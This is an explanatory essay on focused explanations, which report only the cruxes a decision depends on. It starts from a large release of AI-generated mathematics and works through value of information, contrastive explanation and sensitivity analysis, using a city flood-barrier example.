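# Explaining only what a decision hinges on

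## The proposal and the problem it answers

A focused explanation gives a decision-maker only the considerations that bear on a stated decision. Officials who brief ministers have long done something like this. The idea has become more pressing because AI systems now produce proofs, forecasts and other findings faster than people can study them. Someone who has to act on these findings often cannot wait until anybody fully understands them. One proposed answer is to tell that person only what would change the choice, instead of aiming for full understanding.

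### 722 manuscripts in one day

Mathematics offers a current case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The results comprised 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given the model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI claimed more than 100 solved problems by 21 September.

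The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid tier of the company's chatbot, so the 372 results took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost fourteen years.

Checking has gone more slowly than production. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results (*On mass-produced math*, 2026), which leaves more than 200 of the 372 without one. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) gives about the same share. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication because a sign error had spoiled an argument in one and a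 construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company repaired fourteen more, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at the frontier. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician cited by Infobae, expects most of the papers to be correct or correctable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

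Even with a Lean proof, the computer confirms only that the formal argument establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the release. The worry has a precedent. In September OpenAI had published a solution, with Lean code, to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the code with the paper and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. If he is right, the Lean code did not verify the paper's proof, and OpenAI had published no paper explaining the proof that the code did verify.

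Understanding a result is separate from knowing that it is correct. A week before this release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a body of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, set out norms for such releases in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The document has a section for papers "not yet understood by anybody", and AGMAI asks laboratories to publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result. OpenAI published ten such summaries. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

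Adding people does not quickly solve this problem. Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics. A committee of five physicists held it back for about a month while they examined it, and had released it by late November. The hostile blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* says the committee's assessments mostly checked that the Lean code matched the claims in words, and that the assessments of two further parts were highly incomplete.

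Mathematicians can spend years on all this if necessary, and many want to, because their goal is to understand it. Other people have narrower needs. The longest-awaited result that Leech and colleagues discuss has a 199-page proof. It states that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. They see no practical use for the result. It removes chance from some algorithms that test whether a number is prime, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast. So an engineer choosing a primality test needs to know only that the result gives no reason to switch from the current one. That wouldn't help a number theorist who wants to understand the proof.

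### The proposal and where it comes from

That one line to the engineer is a small example of what this approach proposes. Several groups of researchers have developed parts of the proposal, most of them while working on other problems.

The oldest piece comes from decision analysis, where the value of information measures how much a decision-maker's expected payoff rises from learning something before choosing. People who model costs or climates use sensitivity analysis to see which inputs could change the result. In scenario discovery, planners who cannot agree on the probabilities search many simulated futures for the few conditions under which a plan fails. Forecasters who disagree look for the questions their disagreement depends on. Machine learning researchers have worked out how to tell someone refused a loan by a bank's model what small change to the application would have changed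 the outcome (a counterfactual explanation), or which facts in it were enough to determine the outcome whatever the others had been (a sufficient reason). Some AI safety researchers want two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, hoping the debate will narrow to a point the judge can check.

These methods make quite different assumptions. For instance, value of information needs probabilities, while scenario discovery is meant for people who have not agreed on any. But in all of them, a fact's relevance depends on whether it could change an outcome that somebody cares about.

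### Why every explanation leaves things out

Every explanation leaves something out. The causes of a single flood include the weather, the shape of the valley and decisions made by people long dead, and anyone who explains the flood picks a few of them. So although cutting an explanation down can sound like withholding something, people can only dispute how to choose what to include.

Bas van Fraassen gave an influential account of this selection in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. In one of his examples, the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than some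 other fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone. Each reading requires a very different answer. On this view, context supplies the contrast and the standard of relevance, so an explanation can be true and still fail to answer what the person asked.

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton argued that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a difference between their histories, namely a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of what didn't. His best-known example is paresis, a late form of syphilis that only a small fraction of people with the disease develop. Because paresis is so rare even among them, the fact that Jones had syphilis does little to explain why he developed it. His syphilis explains very well why he developed paresis rather than Smith, if Smith never had syphilis, but not why he did rather than Doe,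 if Doe had syphilis too. A contrast can make an explanation both shorter and better because it leaves out everything the two cases share.

In a decision, the other options already provide the contrast. If a city asks why it should build a flood barrier rather than do without one, the explanation can leave out whatever is equally true either way. This only loosely matches Lipton's approach, because he explained past events by their causes, whereas someone facing a choice compares the likely results of each option.

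Tim Miller brought this philosophy together with experimental psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review for people who build explanations for AI systems. He found that people ask contrastive questions and neither give nor expect the whole cause of an event. Instead, they select one or two causes, favouring those that are abnormal or that somebody intended. He also concluded that causes make more satisfying explanations than probabilities or statistics.

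Miller's review supports one half of the proposal but raises a problem for the other. People are used to short, selective explanations, so offering them is not strange. But the causes people naturally pick need not be the ones a decision depends on. A burst dam makes a better story than a revised probability of flooding, yet the revised probability may be what should change the city's decision. The proposal requires explanations that improve people's choices, and these may not be the ones people find satisfying.

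### Explanation as a means to an end

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models intelligible, ran into the same question from the practical side. They had many methods but little agreement on what the methods were for. Oliver Buchholz, in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), traced the disagreement to what one explains, to whom, how, and why. He borrowed a principle from epistemology, that different ends rationally call for different means. The topic, the audience and the goal together make up the end, and the method of explanation is the means. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a method suits a particular topic, audience and goal, but not whether it explains well in general. Buchholz uses the scheme to sort existing methods and to judge them. A developer looking for a fault in a loan model and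 an applicant the model turned down may reasonably want quite different explanations, neither of which is the only correct one.

Buchholz leaves the goal open, while under the proposal the goal is always a better decision. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman have made the most explicit case for this narrower view, which Hullman sets out in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* They want anyone who proposes an explanation method to define a task it helps with as a decision problem, and to say how they expect people to use the explanation. Hullman complains that many papers in the field do neither and instead measure whether people find an explanation intuitive.

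Suppose a model predicts from a patient's records whether the patient will recover, and an explanation lists the entries that mattered most to the prediction. This exact statement of the task implies that an ideal reasoner who already has the records and the prediction, and knows how both relate to recovery, gains nothing from the list. It only restates information she already has, and may leave some out. Hullman accepts this and reasonably concludes that such explanations can help only because real people are not ideal reasoners and don't use all the information they have. (An explanation that adds new information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct, could help even an ideal reasoner.) Cutting down 722 manuscripts would likewise leave a reader with unlimited time and skill worse off. The benefit comes entirely from the limits of human readers, so it has to be measured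 on them.

The three authors suggest calculating two figures before any such experiment. The first is how much an ideal reasoner would gain from knowing the details of each case, compared with making the single best choice for all cases alike. If that gain is small, no explanation of those details can help anyone much. The second requires collecting people's own predictions, and is how much an ideal reasoner who had only those predictions would gain from seeing the details as well. A randomised experiment, in which some people get the explanation and others do not, is worth running only if both figures are large. Without them, a disappointing result is hard to interpret, because the explanation may have been bad or there may have been nothing to gain.

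### A city and its flood barrier

For example, a city can build a flood barrier for $40 million. Severe flooding has a probability of 0.3 and would cost the city $100 million without the barrier and nothing with it.

This is a decision problem, which has four parts: a set of options, the unknown facts that matter, the payoff of each option under each set of facts, and the probabilities of those facts. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the decision-maker. Here the payoffs are costs, so they are negative. An option's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

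| Option | Severe flood (probability 0.3) | No severe flood (probability 0.7) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Do not build | −100 | 0 | −30 |

Building the barrier costs 40. Going without it has an expected cost of 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of a flood. The city's *p* is 0.3, so going without costs 30 in expectation and the city does not build. The two costs are equal when *p* is 0.4. This is the decision threshold, the value at which the best option changes.

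Suppose an AI system reports many findings about the river. One, about rainfall, raises the probability of flooding from 0.3 to 0.35. Even if this finding is sound, the expected loss rises only to 35, so the city still should not build. Another, about a weak embankment upstream, would instead raise the probability to 0.45. The expected loss would then be 45, and the city should build. A focused explanation reports the embankment and leaves out the rainfall.

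Suppose instead that the survey finds the embankment sound, and that the 0.3 was already based on that assumption. The survey then changes nothing, so on a literal reading of "only what would change the choice" the city would be told nothing. That seems wrong, because the decision still depends on the embankment, and a city that knows this can send someone to inspect it every spring. A crux is a question whose answer, had it been different, would have changed the decision or forecast. The state of the embankment is a crux whichever way the survey comes out. The proposal makes most sense if it means reporting cruxes, including those whose answers leave the choice unchanged.

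The proposal's prospects depend on three questions. The first is whether anyone can find the decisive considerations. Testing the findings one at a time can miss them. If two findings each add 0.06 to the probability of flooding, either one alone would bring it to 0.36, below the city's threshold for building a barrier, but both together would bring it to 0.42, above the threshold. Testing each finding separately would therefore discard both, and the city would not build a barrier that it should have built. Also, if no person can read all the findings, a machine has to choose among them, and people need a way to check its choice.

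The second question is whether the decisive considerations stay few. A mayor can take in three cruxes, but if the cruxes multiply along with the findings, the mayor ends up with another pile that nobody has time to read.

The third question is who chooses the options and numbers on which everything above depended. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against a physics degree because she would probably regret it. If she would regret it because the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation, because of values that the counsellor's measure of regret left out. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanation has to cover wrongly specified decision problems. The city's figure of 100 for a severe flood raises the same difficulty, since whoever arrived at it had to decide whose losses to count.

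## Value of information: what is worth telling a decision-maker

The city in the example could survey the river before deciding on its barrier. To decide how much to pay for a survey, it has to estimate what the results would be worth before it has them. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out how to do this in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard extended the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Anyone advising a decision-maker can use the same calculation to pick out the findings that matter to the decision.

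### Pricing a finding

Without new information, a decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected payoff:

*R*₀ = maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* stands for the unknown facts (a severe flood or none), *p*(*s*) for their probability, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of option *a* given those facts. For the city, *R*₀ is −30, which it gets by not building.

Now suppose a signal arrives first. A signal is anything whose content depends on the facts, such as the result of a survey. On seeing the result *v*, the decision-maker revises the probabilities to *p*(*s* | *v*) and only then picks an option. Nobody knows beforehand which result will come, so the formula averages over them:

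*R*ᵥ = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) · maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *v*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

The value of information is *R*ᵥ − *R*₀. It is at most the value of perfect information, which here means learning for certain whether the flood will come. The city has a 0.3 probability of learning that it will, in which case it builds the barrier for $40 million, and a 0.7 probability of learning that it won't, in which case it spends nothing. The average cost is $12 million instead of $30 million, so perfect information is worth $18 million, and no study of the river could be worth more to this city.

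Real surveys are less conclusive. Suppose that a survey of the embankment has a 0.4 chance of raising the probability of flooding to 0.6, and a 0.6 chance of lowering it to 0.1. (These must average out at the current estimate of 0.3, because if the city expected the survey to raise its estimate on balance, it should have raised it already.) After the first result the city builds and pays 40. After the second it does not build, and its expected loss is 10. The weighted average is 22, so the survey is worth 8.

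A rainfall survey might move the probability to 0.36 or 0.24, with equal chance. Both are below the decision threshold of 0.4, so the city leaves the barrier unbuilt either way. The survey is worth nothing because the city's expected loss is still 30.

A signal's value is never negative for an ideal reasoner, because she can ignore the signal. If she sticks to her old choice whatever the result, she gets *R*₀ on average, since the revised probabilities average back to the original ones. Choosing again after each result cannot do worse on average. This argument assumes that she knows how reliable the signal is, revises her probabilities correctly, and pays nothing for the signal. The city should not buy the embankment survey if it costs $10 million, for example.

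All this prices a survey before the result is in. An adviser who already has the result needs some way to score the result itself, and the linguist van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, sets out two. One of them asks how much better the best option now looks than the option the decision-maker would otherwise have taken. The other compares her expected payoff now with her expected payoff before. For the embankment survey they give very different scores:

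| Result | Chance | Gain over the old choice | Change in expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of flooding rises to 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 | −10 |
| Probability of flooding falls to 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 20 |
| Average | | 8 | 8 |

The averages always agree, as van Rooy notes. But an adviser who judged each answer by its gain over the old choice would report only the bad news, even though the question was worth $8 million before anyone answered it. This is another reason to report a crux whatever the answer is.

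### Bits and payoffs

Information theory instead measures a finding by how much it reduces uncertainty, regardless of what anyone means to do with it. The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The rainfall survey carries about 0.012 bits on average and is worth nothing. Two more imaginary surveys, one of the snow upstream and one of the soil, show that it is not worthless because it carries so little information.

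| Survey | Probability of flooding afterwards | Bits | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 1 (chance 0.3) or 0 (chance 0.7) | 0.881 | 18 |
| Embankment | 0.6 (chance 0.4) or 0.1 (chance 0.6) | 0.212 | 8 |
| Snow | 0 (chance 0.2) or 0.375 (chance 0.8) | 0.118 | 0 |
| Soil | 0.45 (chance 0.2) or 0.2625 (chance 0.8) | 0.018 | 1 |
| Rainfall | 0.36 or 0.24 (chance 0.5 each) | 0.012 | 0 |

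The snow survey can rule out a flood, and it carries more than six times as many bits as the soil survey. But it is worth nothing to the city, because neither of its results would make the city build. The soil survey has a one-in-five chance of raising the probability of a flood to 0.45, just past the threshold, where building saves 5, so the survey is worth 1. An AI system that ranked its findings by how much they reduced uncertainty would report the snow survey first.

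### Why most findings have no rank of their own

The snow survey would be useful to a different decision-maker. Suppose a campsite beside the river can close for the season at a cost of $1 million, or stay open and lose $20 million if there is a severe flood. Its decision threshold is 0.05, so at the current probability of 0.3 it should close. Both possible results of the embankment survey, 0.6 and 0.1, are also above the threshold, so the campsite would close either way and the survey is worth nothing to it. The snow survey has a one-in-five chance of showing that the campsite can safely open, which would save $1 million, so that survey is worth $0.2 million. The campsite should therefore rank the two surveys in the opposite order from the city, even though both face the same flood.

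In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first. This means that someone who knew only the first could produce the second by dropping detail or adding random noise. With a yes-or-no fact and two possible results per survey, the condition holds when the two probabilities that the worse survey can produce lie between the two that the better one can produce. The rainfall survey's 0.24 and 0.36 lie between the embankment survey's 0.1 and 0.6, so nobody should prefer the rainfall survey for any decision. The snow survey's 0 and 0.375 don't lie between 0.1 and 0.6, or the other way round, so by Blackwell's theorem the snow survey is better for some decisions and the embankment survey for others.

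van Rooy gives the version for questions with exact answers. One question is worth at least as much as another for every decision only if its answer always settles the other one too. "Which districts will flood?" beats "Will the northern district flood?" in this sense. But there is no such ranking between "Will the northern district flood?" and "How long will the water stay?", and most pairs of questions are like that.

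This is awkward for anyone who hopes to publish a single digest of a large body of machine results. Omitting garbled copies of what the digest already contains does no harm to an ideal reader, but any other omission could harm a reader facing some decision. The publisher can't tell whether it will without specifying the decision.

### What an explanation can add

So far the findings have been new facts about the river. Many explanations contain no new facts, because they only rework a model's inputs and predictions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the theory to such explanations. They want researchers to calculate two figures before any experiment. The theoretic value is an ideal reasoner's gain from the details of each case, and the human-complementary value is what those details add to people's unaided decisions. A randomised experiment then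 measures the behavioural value, which is how much better real people decide with the explanation than without it.

The theoretic value of an explanation depends only on the decision problem, not on the explanation itself, because an ideal reasoner who has a model's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Guo and colleagues prove this from Blackwell's theorem. She can produce the explanation from the inputs and the prediction without knowing anything more about the facts, and if she is given all three, she can ignore the explanation. Each set of information is therefore at least as good as the other for every decision, so the two are worth the same. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing if she has everything the model had.

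An explanation can therefore help only by making up for the limits of real people, and Guo and colleagues describe two ways it might do so. Some people extract too little from the details, and may find a short list of the important entries easier to use. Others have sound beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation may help them judge when to go along with the model. Someone who doesn't know how the records or the predictions relate to the outcome is harder to help. She has nothing to check the explanation against, so only new information would help her.

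It matters a great deal whether a short explanation supplements the full record or replaces it. Guo and colleagues calculate the difference for a biopsy decision, using hospital data that include chest X-rays. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores 0.5 either way. The details of each case are worth about 0.12 to an ideal reasoner, roughly a quarter of what she would score without them. If she sees only an explanation, showing her a similar past case is worth more than marking the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction. But every explanation on its own is worth far less than 0.12, so a doctor who received only the explanation would lose most of the record's value.

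Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with real people. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people were not very good at judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, showing them similar reviews raised it by eight, and highlighting words at random raised it by seven.

The last figure makes the other two less convincing. Random highlights cannot point anyone to the suspicious words, so most of the gain from the real highlights probably had some other cause. Perhaps people read more carefully when something was highlighted, or trusted the model more. Highlighting the right words could explain the remaining gain of about 0.03, but the uncertainty around the two estimates (0.07 to 0.13 for the real highlights, 0.03 to 0.10 for the random ones) is wide enough to put even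 that in doubt.

The other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), asked people whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. There was little to gain by the human-complementary measure, because people's unaided decisions already captured almost everything the explanations could have added. For beer, explanations that gave the case for both possible answers changed accuracy by −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to −0.01). So the rule that information never hurts ideal reasoners does not hold for people. Guo and colleagues argue that their measures would have predicted the disappointing result. This is plausible, but they made the calculation afterwards, and two experiments are a weak test.

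Their last demonstration is the most relevant to how short an explanation can be. They trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless ones. The task was to tell which model had produced a given piece of text. The explanations listed and described the most active features inside the model, which are patterns of internal activity identified by a tool called a sparse autoencoder. The list's value to an ideal reasoner rose up to three features and then levelled off close to the maximum, which suggests the list could stop at three.

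In this part of the study, a language model, Qwen3-14B, made the "human" judgements and had also written the descriptions of the features. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. The fourth and fifth features contained almost no new information, but they seem to have helped the model use the information it already had. It is unknown whether people would respond in the same way.

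These measures are also hard to apply to a flood barrier, because they require many past cases with known outcomes. A city builds one barrier and has no such cases to draw on, so it has to supply the probabilities by judgement. Even with many cases, a naive calculation will make the ideal reasoner look infallible if every record is unique, since each record comes with exactly one outcome. The researchers therefore group similar records, so the ceiling they calculate depends partly on the grouping.

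If the payoffs are in dispute, Guo and colleagues suggest checking a signal at every possible decision threshold instead of just one. For a yes-or-no fact, this covers every decision anyone could face. The standard is severe, though, because hardly any signal changes the choice at thresholds close to 0 or 1. In the worst case, almost every signal therefore looks worthless.

### Choosing what to say to someone else

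Linguists reached similar ideas by studying ordinary conversation. In one of van Rooy's examples, someone who wants an Italian newspaper is deciding whether to walk to the station or the palace, and asks where she can buy one. A complete answer would list every place that sells them, but "at the station" is enough because it tells her where to walk, even though the palace may sell them too. Van Rooy ranks answers by how much they help settle the decision. If two answers help equally, he prefers the one that contains less information. This ranking comes close to a formal definition of a focused explanation.

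How much detail an answer needs also depends on the decision. Van Rooy borrows an example from Jonathan Ginzburg: a traveller is asked where she is and replies "Helsinki". She counts as knowing where she is if she is getting off a plane, but not if she is getting out of a taxi.

van Rooy's standard for settling a decision is strict. After the answer, one option must be at least as good as all the others in every case that remains possible. The newspaper answer meets it. The embankment survey never does, because even when it puts the probability of flooding at 0.6 and the city rightly builds, there is still a 0.4 chance that the city will turn out to have wasted $40 million. In most real decisions, an adviser can improve the odds but cannot settle the matter in van Rooy's sense.

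If an adviser cares only about the listener's choice, a useful falsehood is as good as the truth. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) designed a game that separates truth from usefulness. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a page from a software library of linguistic models, describes the game. A speaker knows how much each colour and texture of mushroom is worth, and makes one claim to a listener who has to pick a mushroom from a small set. Green adds 2 points and spots add 1. If no mushroom in the set is green, the true claim "green is worth 2" doesn't help the listener choose, but the false claim "spots are worth 2" may lead them to the best mushroom available.

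The speaker's score for a claim in the model is

λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness − cost

where relevance measures how much the claim helps the listener choose well, and λ runs from 0 (only truth counts) to 1 (only the choice counts). Sumers and colleagues found that people cared about both, and that when the two conflicted they traded one off against the other by degrees. According to Linglib, the best-fitting λ for people whom nobody had nudged either way was 0.55 when they chose their own claim and 0.75 when they decided whether to endorse a given one.

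So people who speak freely do, to some extent, bend the truth to get the listener to choose well. The barrier example shows why an adviser should not, since a number exaggerated to secure one good decision can lead to a bad one later. Suppose the true probability of flooding is 0.45, but the adviser says 0.9 to make sure the city builds. The city builds, as it should. But if the price of the barrier then rises to $60 million, a city that believes the 0.9 will still build, even though the expected loss without the barrier is only $45 million. This adviser at least wanted the city to do well, but some senders do not want that for the listener.

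Even a truthful adviser has to decide when to stop, because each further point takes up the listener's time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which an AI agent decides whether to ask its user another question. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight to London without giving a budget or preferred time will still not want to answer twenty questions. The agent's language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities after each. The agent uses these estimates to calculate the question's value, then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

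Dong and colleagues tried this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, with two language models from 2025. They compared it with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model is confident enough, each tuned to the task. They count 18 conditions out of 20 in which their method matched or beat the best tuned rule. For one of the models they also varied the cost of a question in a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis, where a right answer earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a disease:

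| Cost setting | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

The result in the bottom row should not occur if the agent's estimates are right, because an agent that asks only when it expects a net gain cannot, on average, do worse than one that never asks. Most likely, the language model overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals. The method works best when questions take little time and attention to answer. A minister has little of either to spare, so an AI system that briefed her by the same rule might well tell her too much.

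The researchers also supplied the candidate questions in these experiments and chose a single penalty for asking any of them. They leave open how much attention a question or a finding actually takes from a person. The agent looks only one question ahead, so it will skip two questions that are useless separately but decisive together. In the same way, a city that tests its findings one by one will miss the pair that should have made it build.

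## Sensitivity analysis: which inputs could change the choice

The calculations so far treated the barrier's cost and the flood loss as known. Both are estimates, and a real flood model contains dozens more. The main methods of sensitivity analysis often give different results for which inputs matter, because some measure how much an input changes the model's result and others measure whether it changes the choice.

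### One input at a time

In the simplest method, an analyst sets one input to its lowest plausible value and then its highest, keeps the others at their best estimates, and records the result each time. For the city, the result to record is the advantage of building, or the expected flood loss minus the cost of the barrier. At present it is $30 million − $40 million = −$10 million, so the city does not build.

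Suppose engineers estimate the barrier's cost at 35 to 50, and insurers estimate the loss from a severe flood at 60 to 180. The probability of flooding will be either 0.1 or 0.6, depending on the result of the embankment survey.

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Advantage of building across the range | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of flooding | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | −30 to 20 | 0.4 |
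| Flood loss | 100 | 60 to 180 | −22 to 14 | 133 |
| Barrier cost | 40 | 35 to 50 | −5 to −20 | 30 |

A tornado chart shows the advantage column as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. If an input's bar crosses zero, that input could change the choice by itself. Here, this is true of the probability and the flood loss but not of the barrier's cost.

Threshold analysis finds the exact value at which an input would change the decision. The barrier's cost is closer to its threshold in percentage terms, because it needs to fall by only 25%, while the flood loss has to rise by 33%. But the engineers don't think the cost can fall that far, whereas a flood loss of 133 is well within the insurers' range. So the flood loss is the input that could change the decision. An input's distance from its threshold means little without some idea of how uncertain the input is.

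Tornado charts are popular partly because they are compact. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends well-designed charts because a computerised sensitivity analysis can easily overwhelm a decision-maker with data. To make a tornado chart, the analyst also needs only a range for each input, not probabilities. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, suggest that this may be why analysts resort to them.

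### Several inputs at once

Suppose the best estimate of the barrier's cost rises to $65 million. No bar on the tornado chart now crosses zero. Building is still worse by $5 million if the flood probability is 0.6, and by $11 million if the flood loss is $180 million. But if both inputs are that high, the expected loss is $108 million and building is better by $43 million. If the city relied on the chart, it would wrongly conclude that nothing could change its decision.

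Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. If the inputs are scaled to have equal ranges, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of more fill a hypercube. An analyst who starts at the centre and varies one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside. That ball takes up 79% of the square and 52% of the cube, but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional hypercube. Saltelli concludes that a typical analysis of ten inputs leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored, and compares this to total blindness about what the model does.

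The figure can overstate the problem. Strictly speaking, any finite number of runs covers none of the volume. And if the inputs don't interact, their separate effects add up, so an analyst can calculate the results at the far corners without testing them. But an analyst can't tell from one-at-a-time runs whether the inputs interact.

Global methods vary all the inputs together, drawing their values from probability distributions. The most common of these methods produces Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the result (a standard measure of how widely it spreads). For a result *Y* and an input *X*ᵢ, there are two indices:

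First-order index = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

Total index = E[Var(*Y* | every input except *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned only *X*ᵢ. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if they learned every other input instead, so it includes any effect *X*ᵢ has in combination with other inputs.

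For the city, suppose the flood loss is 60, 100 or 180 with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the barrier costs 35, 40 or 50 with the same probabilities. The first-order indices are then 0.79 for the probability of flooding, 0.11 for the flood loss and 0.02 for the cost. These add up to 0.92, and the remaining 0.08 comes from the interaction between probability and loss, since a larger loss matters more when a flood is more likely. Including that interaction gives total indices of 0.87 for the probability and 0.19 for the loss.

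A global analysis can require many runs of the model. The standard procedure takes *N*(*k* + 2) runs for *k* inputs, where *N* is the size of the random sample. With ten inputs and a sample of 1,000, that makes 12,000 runs, against 21 for a tornado chart. If each run takes a minute, the global analysis takes more than eight days and the tornado chart takes 21 minutes. The elementary-effects method is a compromise that needs fewer runs than the standard procedure. It changes one input at a time, but from many random starting points. With 20 starting points, it would take 220 runs for the same ten inputs.

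Recent work has made global methods easier to automate. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models that value the right to delay or change an investment, reports that the standard estimators need specially arranged runs and cannot handle inputs that depend on one another. It lists several newer techniques that calculate Sobol indices from whatever runs the analyst already has. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026), a study of vehicle design, instead uses Shapley values for inputs that depend on one another. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In that study, the designers are unsure how much weight to give each of their goals.

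*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) applies the idea to data analysis, where researchers can defensibly make different choices, such as which outliers to drop. The paper's framework, DECIDE, takes the results from many combinations of choices, groups the analyses that differ in only one choice, and measures how much the results vary within each group. Sobol indices are a special case of this framework. DECIDE also has rules for cases where many combinations are missing, which would help people working with analyses that other people or machines have already run.

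### Large effects that leave the choice alone

A Sobol index takes no account of the options. To bring them in, an analyst can calculate the value of perfect information about one input, using the same formula as before but supposing that the decision-maker learns only that input before choosing. For the city, the two measures compare as follows:

| What the city learns | Share of variance removed | Value if the barrier costs about 40 | Value if it costs about 65 |
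|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of flooding | 0.79 | 8 | 0 |
| Flood loss | 0.11 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Barrier cost | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability and loss together | 0.98 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

The Sobol indices are the same at both prices if the uncertainty about the price is equally wide. At the higher price, learning the probability of flooding is worth nothing, even though that probability causes 79% of the variance. In the bottom row, learning both inputs together is worth less than the sum of their separate values at the lower price and more than that sum at the higher price, so information values cannot simply be added.

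Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, found the same disagreement in two real models. One estimates the benefits of basins that would hold back flood water along the Danube in Bavaria. The researchers used an unfinished version of this model, with 14 uncertain inputs, to analyze a hypothetical decision on whether to build one basin. Building was the better option by €6.8 million. Of the three inputs they report in detail, the most important was the indirect damage from a flood, with a first-order index of 0.34 and an information value of €215,000. Dike height had an index of 0.05, which looks small but not negligible, yet resolving that uncertainty was worth only €200.

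Lowering the discount rate, the annual percentage by which the model marks down future benefits, from 2% to 1% raised the advantage of building to €27.7 million and reduced every information value to practically zero. The Sobol indices did not change, but the indirect damage was no longer worth investigating for this decision.

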